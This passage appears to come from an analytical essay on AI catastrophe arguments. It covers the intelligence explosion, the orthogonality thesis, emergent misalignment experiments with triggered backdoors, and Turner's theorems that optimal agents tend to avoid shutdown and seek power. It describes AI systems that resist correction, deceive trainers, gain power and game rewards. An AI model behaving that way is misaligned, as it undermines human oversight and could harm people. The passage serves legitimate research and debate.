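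Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That increase is only a little over four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period. By that rough calculation, *r* was around 5, so it can stay well above the 1 needed for an explosion even when ideas get much harder to find.

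Thorstad answers this well by pointing out that a transistor count doesn't measure intelligence. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement in chess ratings. If intelligence behaves like a chess rating, explosive growth in efficiency would produce only steady growth in intelligence.

How steady that climb looks depends on the scale, though. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. The feedback loop also depends on how much research the software can do, not on a measure of its intelligence. Doubling the software's efficiency gives a lab twice as many automated researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer. Thorstad's point is a stronger objection to the next step, from many automated researchers to superintelligence. A vast number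 of human-level researchers is not yet a superintelligence in the qualitative sense, and the model cannot guarantee that their work would produce one.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the supply of chips stays fixed while the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold, most of them may spend their time waiting to run tests.

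Whitfill and Wu express this worry as a quantity they can estimate, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, a lab short of chips can compensate with more thought, for instance by designing its experiments more carefully. An explosion then happens under the same condition as in the simple model, that *r* is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research effort can achieve, and an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

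One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. The baseline model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. A second model counted experiments instead of raw computing power, because a lab may need to run a nearly-as-large experiment to learn something about a large model, and those experiments became more expensive as models grew. This model gave an estimate of about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

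The two models give opposite answers from the same 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. Their data are also thin, since they had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024 and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This weakens the second model most, because applying the same ratio every year amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

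Davidson and Eth reply to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments as research advances. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this does not help, because better algorithms also raise the standard for what counts as a large model, so the number of large experiments stays the same. A lab could then avoid the bottleneck only by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

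Automated researchers might be very good at that, which would ease the bottleneck. But small experiments would miss algorithms that show their worth only at large scale. Such algorithms are a bigger problem for the explosion here than in the dispute about measuring *r*.

Training time is the other obstacle that Davidson and Eth discuss. At *r* = 2 the fifth doubling takes only 3 months, about as long as a large training run. They answer that greater efficiency could also shorten training runs. It could, but a lab that uses a gain to finish training sooner cannot use the same gain to train a better model.

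People could also be the bottleneck if AI learns to do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on how much AI could then multiply research capacity, even with unlimited computing power. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ, which must be below 1, measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. With α at 90% and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the human researchers could do alone. If σ is 0, meaning progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another, it is 10 times.

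A bottleneck rules out endless acceleration, but progress can still accelerate a great deal first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data and of the computing power needed to run the automated researchers. To show that nothing dramatic will happen, a sceptic has to show that one of these bottlenecks would limit progress early, and so far nobody has measured them well enough to do so.

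### What OpenAI's models show

For most of this debate, the companies kept the relevant figures to themselves. In November 2026 some of them came out.

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to use loss as a shared measure for setting safety limits. A summary on overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki added that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could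 conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

That startling change might be what the beginning of an explosion looks like, but it also has a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. On this account, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI making up for lost progress. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

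The long period before 2026 when loss stayed flat supports gw's reading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Those gains came mostly from later stages of training that pretraining loss does not measure, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

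Loss could stay flat while capability rose, and it can also fall sharply without a matching rise in capability. Broader measures of capability did not show the same break in 2026. METR has since hypothesised that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The measurements are also open to doubt because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed the way it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

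In December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica describes one drawback, that a cap on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### How much of the research AI does

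METR gathered more direct evidence inside Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

The main estimate, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports it, is that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.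 (That is a share of the speed-up, not of the research.)

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

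Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Part of the progress comes from using more computing power, so algorithmic progress has to increase two to three times for the total to double. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as researchers, and if the two matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, equivalent to giving every researcher at Anthropic ten working days for each calendar day.

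Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's figure follows from assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because its own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

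The acceleration was close to a threshold in Anthropic's rules, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

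### Faster progress is not yet an explosion

If a lab doubled its rate of progress and stayed at that pace, it would make ten years' worth of progress at the old rate in five years. That would be a big change but not an explosion, in which progress would keep getting faster each year. A single doubling could be either a one-time speedup or the start of an explosion.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the anonymous writer nostalgebraist makes the same point by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's progress on a public version of the capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and its pace was roughly steady before and after. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so the same cause, large-scale reinforcement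 learning, might explain Anthropic's as well.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. Progress sped up on only three of its four measures. The exception was a test that gives models just five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

METR's staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and they still attribute most of the current speed-up to AI doing research. But even if they are right, *r* could be below 1, because automation gives a large one-off boost as AI takes over tasks that people used to do. Whether the boost then grows depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a year of faster progress is little evidence of that. Cotra notes that even maintaining the doubled pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing. The simple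 model also has a fixed supply of chips, whereas Anthropic's supply has been increasing throughout.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better evidence of compounding would be doubling times that shorten repeatedly, on several measures, by more than the growth in computing power can explain. Seeing the same pattern in open-ended research would also help, but there Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

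### If there is no explosion

The wider argument for catastrophe does not depend on this premise. AI went from barely recognising photographs to producing groundbreaking mathematics in under fifteen years, and for most of that time people did nearly all the research. If *r* is below 1, progress from automated research alone will peter out, but more chips, money and human effort can still lead to superintelligence. Rejecting the explosion is therefore a reason to expect superintelligence later, but not yet a reason to expect that it will never come or that it will be safe.

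An intelligence explosion would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. A system could become very capable in a few months and still have good goals, or have bad goals but lack the means to act on them. Luuk argues that physical experiments would slow even a superintelligence if it needed new technology to gain power. In Luuk's simulations, a system that always picked the best available idea still took about 95 times as long to finish in a physical setting as in a digital one. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long, so the simulations illustrate the argument more than they prove it. Luuk accepts that this protection is much weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

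The speed of AI progress mainly affects how people could respond. In a slow rise, several companies and governments would probably have systems of similar strength, and mistakes with weaker systems would give warning about stronger ones. In an explosion that lasted months, one lab could get far ahead before outsiders noticed. Davidson and Eth point out that most proposals for regulating AI involve tracking chips, which would be of little use if the dangerous progress came from software running on chips a lab already owned.

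## Whether a highly intelligent system could have any goal

However fast AI becomes superintelligent, it is dangerous in the way the argument describes only if its goals can be bad. The orthogonality thesis says that they can, however intelligent the system is. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". (Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point's position on one puts no limit on its position on the other.)

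Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still plan his life brilliantly around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

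The orthogonality thesis has a few exceptions. An agent that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material.

### Four versions of the claim

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength.

| Version | Claim | What it adds to the argument for catastrophe |
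| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | Some possible mind combines great intelligence with a terrible or pointless goal | Intelligence alone does not guarantee safety |
| Buildable | People could build such a mind | The danger is physically real, if somebody builds one on purpose or by mistake |
| Equally easy | Building it would be no harder than building an equally intelligent mind with any other goal | Nothing in the engineering steers developers away from bad goals |
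| Likely | The training that developers actually use tends to produce such minds | A reason to expect bad goals |

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, has a weak form that matches the "possible" row and a strong form that is close to "equally easy". The strong form holds that a mind that pursues paperclips need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and that making one involves no difficulty beyond what the goal itself requires. Even the strong form is about what a designer could make, and today's developers train their systems without designing their goals.

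Only the "likely" version of the orthogonality thesis supports the claim that superintelligence would probably have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments are about what is possible, but readers have taken them to show much more. In one small poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The wording may have misled them, since in another version of the poll 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

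The orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, does not establish that a deadly goal is likely. It is a mistake to conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly have one just because human survival is compatible with only a tiny fraction of possible goals. That would follow if developers picked goals at random. But a selection process can reliably produce rare outcomes, which is why most books are readable even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The likelihood of a deadly goal depends on how far training resembles writing a book, which the thesis does not cover.

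### Hume and the paperclip maximizer

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. On this view, reason helps people get what they want but does not determine what they want, so better reasoning would not give a machine a concern for people that it lacked. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never form them.

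The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which Tarsney traces to 2003. It is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could fully understand that its makers wanted only enough for the office. Knowing this would help it predict their actions but would not change its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a highly intelligent machine with the goal of maximizing paperclips considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because that is its only standard. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the machine switched to preserving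 ecosystems, and promised 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that saw this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes what the thesis is supposed to establish, that a superintelligence can have such a stable final goal.

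### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong tries to show how much a person has to believe to deny the thesis. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could run AIXI, but if something like it could use its unlimited resources to design a machine that pursues the same goal and could exist in our universe, then such a machine is physically possible. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for some goals, even a highly motivated human society could not build such a machine in a million years.

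For machines at the human level, Armstrong points to the range of goals that people already have, from those of saints to those of serial killers. Threatening someone with a gun widens the range further, because it can make them put all their ability into almost any task without making them less intelligent. A developer could write a single program with one part that makes the threat and another that carries out the task.

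In his best argument, somebody builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what different actions would lead to, and connects it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI asks the oracle what each action would do and takes the one that best serves its goal, so together they amount to a superintelligence with that goal. An opponent has to say that nobody could build the oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. The argument needs only the superintelligence's skill at prediction, so it still holds if a good superintelligence would refuse to help a murderer, because that refusal would come from its goals.

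Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more plausible for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it. He sees it mainly as a warning to developers that they cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligence would be out of human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they argue that the two claims can't be combined, because the first is true of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A system with only instrumental intelligence might never reflect, but then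 it is hard to see how it would become a threat. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, plays Go at a superhuman level but isn't dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the usual story, it works out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, yet it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this arbitrary, because a system that can look beyond the game and consider its power supply should also be able to consider whether winning is worth it.

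Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that a superintelligence could consider moral objections to its goal and pursue it anyway. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them. Häggström adds that for a system that cares only about Go, "bad" can only mean "fewer games won". In that sense, killing everyone is not bad, other things being equal, and a more intelligent system would be better at rejecting the false claim that it is.

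The argument avoids the charge of ambiguity if both premises use the same broad sense of intelligence, one that covers what a system can do but not what it is trying to do. Müller and Cannon consider this reply, which implies that a system could have moral insight without being motivated to act on it, and say that it needs its own defence.

They are also right that people revise their goals after thinking about them. Dung answers that people do not give up their basic drives to breathe and eat, and that AI may differ from people anyway. Hunger strikers complicate the example of eating. Häggström's mechanism also requires a system that judges every change against one clear goal. People have many vague, conflicting goals, and they revise some in the light of others. An AI with similar goals might do the same, and nobody knows which goals it would end up with.

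### Would it see what is good?

If there are moral facts, as there are mathematical facts, a superintelligence ought to be good at discovering them. Häggström shows that this would make the machine safe only if three conditions hold. Moral realism must be true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. An intelligent enough agent must be able to find out which things they are. And knowing that something is right must move the agent to do it, a view philosophers call moral internalism. Without internalism, the paperclip maximizer could know that killing is wrong, much as it knows that killing breaks one of the Ten Commandments, and still kill everyone.

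Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

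Dung argues that even the strictest internalism would not protect anyone from a superintelligence. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict how a machine will behave.

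A moral realist might answer that a mind unable to make genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and so is not really superintelligent. Bostrom allows for this, since a system could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Such a system would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it superintelligent.

The moral truth also might not favour us. Häggström cites Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that, if maximising pleasure were the right thing to do, a perfectly moral machine might rebuild all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström doubts that all three assumptions hold, but thinks the chance that they do should somewhat lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

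### What selection and training favour

The range of possible goals could also be narrower than the thesis suggests without every system ending up with moral goals. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, raises the possibility that as systems develop, their goals settle at one of a limited number of end points.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that competition among self-improving systems should favor those that value intelligence for its own sake. It accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that one would win this competition. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating its goal as its understanding of the world changes, since "paperclip" is not a category in fundamental physics, and it must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. The essay also cites humans, whose evolved urges to explore and win status have led to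 rockets and particle physics.

But the essay admits that a paperclip maximizer can value intelligence as a means and improve itself just as much. Translating its goal may take very little effort. A system that defeats its rivals early might face little competition afterwards. The essay replies that holding on to power would still take a great deal of intelligence, but a system can need intelligence without having it as a final goal. One commenter objected that ants have done very well without much of it. In any case, the argument is stronger against paperclip maximizers than against catastrophe. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would have many uses for the land and energy that people depend on, and the essay itself doesn't expect it to love humans.

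Other pressures could favour goals that suit people better. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* mentions that nearly all developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, which could matter more than how many bad goals are possible. It also suggests that a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without gaining a real sense of social responsibility. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, similarly suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system that failed to learn one would probably be worse at the other. Dung replies that this concerns moral understanding and leaves open what the system would be motivated to do.

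*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* defends nearly the opposite view. It argues that once a system is capable enough to behave well in training whatever its goals are, good behaviour is no longer evidence of what those goals are, so nothing in training keeps them from drifting. This could happen, but only if the system already deceives its trainers reliably and its goals are stored separately enough from its abilities that they can change without damaging those abilities.

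Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that goals and abilities can be separate. Dung notes that developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a pointless one. Systems that play video games often become very good at collecting points without playing as intended, for example by going round in circles forever. If the reward counts as the system's goal, skill and goal vary independently in these cases. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for a superintelligence, whose much wider abilities developers might not be able to train with just any reward.

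### Language models learn values and abilities together

Language models learn from text written by people, which is full of human values. Heylighen (2026) concludes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

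Heylighen also argues that a mind with a single rigid goal could not be very intelligent. There are too many possible plans for any computer to search them all, so a thinking system needs a sense of what is relevant. People get theirs from many competing values, and language models get theirs from human writing. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, burrowing rodents and an endless list of other things.

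This is a good reason to doubt that future AI will look like the paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't show that values and intelligence are inseparable. A system can judge relevance by what has worked before. Chess programs do this when they ignore most legal moves, and their only goal is to win. Heylighen also assumes that authors rarely write out plans for murder or theft, but most crime fiction contains them, and a model trained on many thrillers can write a convincing villain. Human text therefore supplies many sets of values, and something else has to determine which of them a model acts on. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a weaker claim than Heylighen does. It accepts that a system could have any final goal, but doubts that morality would be just as absent from how the system pursues it.

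### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have tested how closely a model's values are tied to its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI.

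The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. It said AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less often.

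Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was secretly giving bad code to someone who trusted it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain trigger, and that model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A developer who didn't know the trigger could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

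Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports instead of code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and more than 99% of the answers were coherent. Coherence requires much less than intelligence, but it shows that the training had not simply broken the models.

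These results are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that a language model's knowledge and values are inseparable. Training on a few thousand examples changed how the models treated people but left them able to write sensible answers. The values did not change at random, however. A model trained on flawed code gave answers that favored domination and dictators, something like a stock villain, which is a character it could have learned from human text.

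Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe a likely mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Inside the affected models, they found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". It responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and turning it up or down made misaligned answers more or less common. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore an affected model.

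So values in these models seem to be linked, and training a model on some of them can bring in others. That could help developers, because good conduct in one area might spread to others as bad conduct did. But a small mistake in the training data can also cause harm in unrelated areas that no one is checking. None of the experiments shows a model acquiring a stable final goal, since a model that praises tyranny in one answer out of five and is helpful in the other four is not pursuing tyranny. The links between values also come from human text, and labs now add a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That training is closer to Dung's video games, and enough of it might weaken the links.

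## Whether different goals lead to seeking power

A superintelligence with a strange goal is dangerous only if the goal leads it to do something harmful. The instrumental convergence thesis, if true, explains why it might. According to the thesis, an agent will tend to want things like survival and resources whatever its final goal is.

### What almost any goal seems to require

Omohundro called these shared goals "drives", and Bostrom later drew up a similar list. Four items are on both:

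- Survival. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, an agent can do nothing for its goal once somebody has turned it off.
- Keeping its final goals. A paperclip maximizer that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them.
- Self-improvement. A more intelligent agent predicts the results of its actions better and finds better plans.
- Resources. Energy, money, materials and computing power help with nearly any project.

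Bostrom adds better technology, which lets an agent do more with the same resources. Carlsmith and others group most of these items under "power". Tarsney argues that they belong together because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, while resources, information and intelligence all increase what an agent can do.

No item on the list helps with every goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes a superintelligence called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or redesign itself would delay the delivery. Bostrom's thesis allows for such cases, since it covers only "a wide range" of goals and situations. But it doesn't specify how wide that range is, or whether it includes the goals that real systems will have.

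### Three claims about power

Thorstad separates three claims that people often make under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the third claim supports the conclusion that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and the first two can be true without it.

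Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not seek it, because pursuing power has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, since it would take a great deal of time and would probably fail. Some people answer that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about what the agent wants. This reply is only partly right, because greater ability usually makes an attempt quicker and more likely to succeed, whatever the agent wants.

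The second claim doesn't establish the third because power comes in degrees. Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, which is a way of pursuing power. Very few people seek control of the whole world, partly because they would fail but also because most don't find the prospect attractive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that countries compete for power but do not always obliterate their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live there.

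These are objections to informal arguments, and several researchers have tried to do better by proving theorems about power.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, its reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value, and when γ is close to 1, delay barely reduces it.

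Turner and colleagues fix the environment and ask what the best policy looks like for most reward functions, whereas most work in this field fixes the reward function and looks for the best policy.

In a simple example, a robot can either let people switch it off or stay on. If it is switched off, it ends in a single state, Off. If it stays on, it can go to any one of three states, A, B or C, and remain there. The robot is so patient that only the reward in its end state matters. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. Off is therefore best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best with probability 99/100.

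The theorem doesn't require rewards to be random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown is best in the six assignments that give Off the highest reward. Swapping Off's reward with A's in each of those six produces six assignments in which staying on is best, and swapping it with B's or C's produces another 12. Staying on is therefore best in 18 of the 24 assignments.

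Turner and colleagues generalise this swap. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the same structure but different states. Then, under certain conditions, every reward function that favours the smaller set can be paired with a reshuffled version that favours the larger one. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least as many reshuffled versions of a reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. It does not guarantee the three-to-one margin found in this example.

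Formal models usually represent shutdown as a state from which no other state can be reached, so the result applies directly to shutdown. One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. A ghost stands to the left, so moving left ends the game, while moving right keeps thousands of other possibilities open. For most ways of scoring the game, a patient optimal player therefore does not move left.

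### Power as the average of what an agent could achieve

The paper also defines power, as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and the average is over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

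If each reward in the robot example is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the robot can choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The best policy doesn't always seek power in this sense. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another leads to a position with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach two of those three. The second route is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best of the three end states is usually one of those two, and going through the more powerful position is then a detour.

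### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem sees the whole state of its surroundings, faces a finite number of states and follows an optimal policy. The strongest results about shutdown also require it to be extremely patient. Real AI systems see only part of their surroundings, and even those that play games better than any person rarely play optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligence would seek power. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

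*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirements of full information and optimal choice. It shows that the same voting argument works for any decision-making procedure that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing what the procedure aims at can change which option it picks. Procedures of very different quality meet this condition. However, the results concern most settings of the procedure's aim, and developers don't choose that aim at random.

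Turner's (2022) thesis drew a stronger conclusion from this work, that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with ours. The argument also needs evidence about training to show that agents are likely to have such goals.

### When goals come from training

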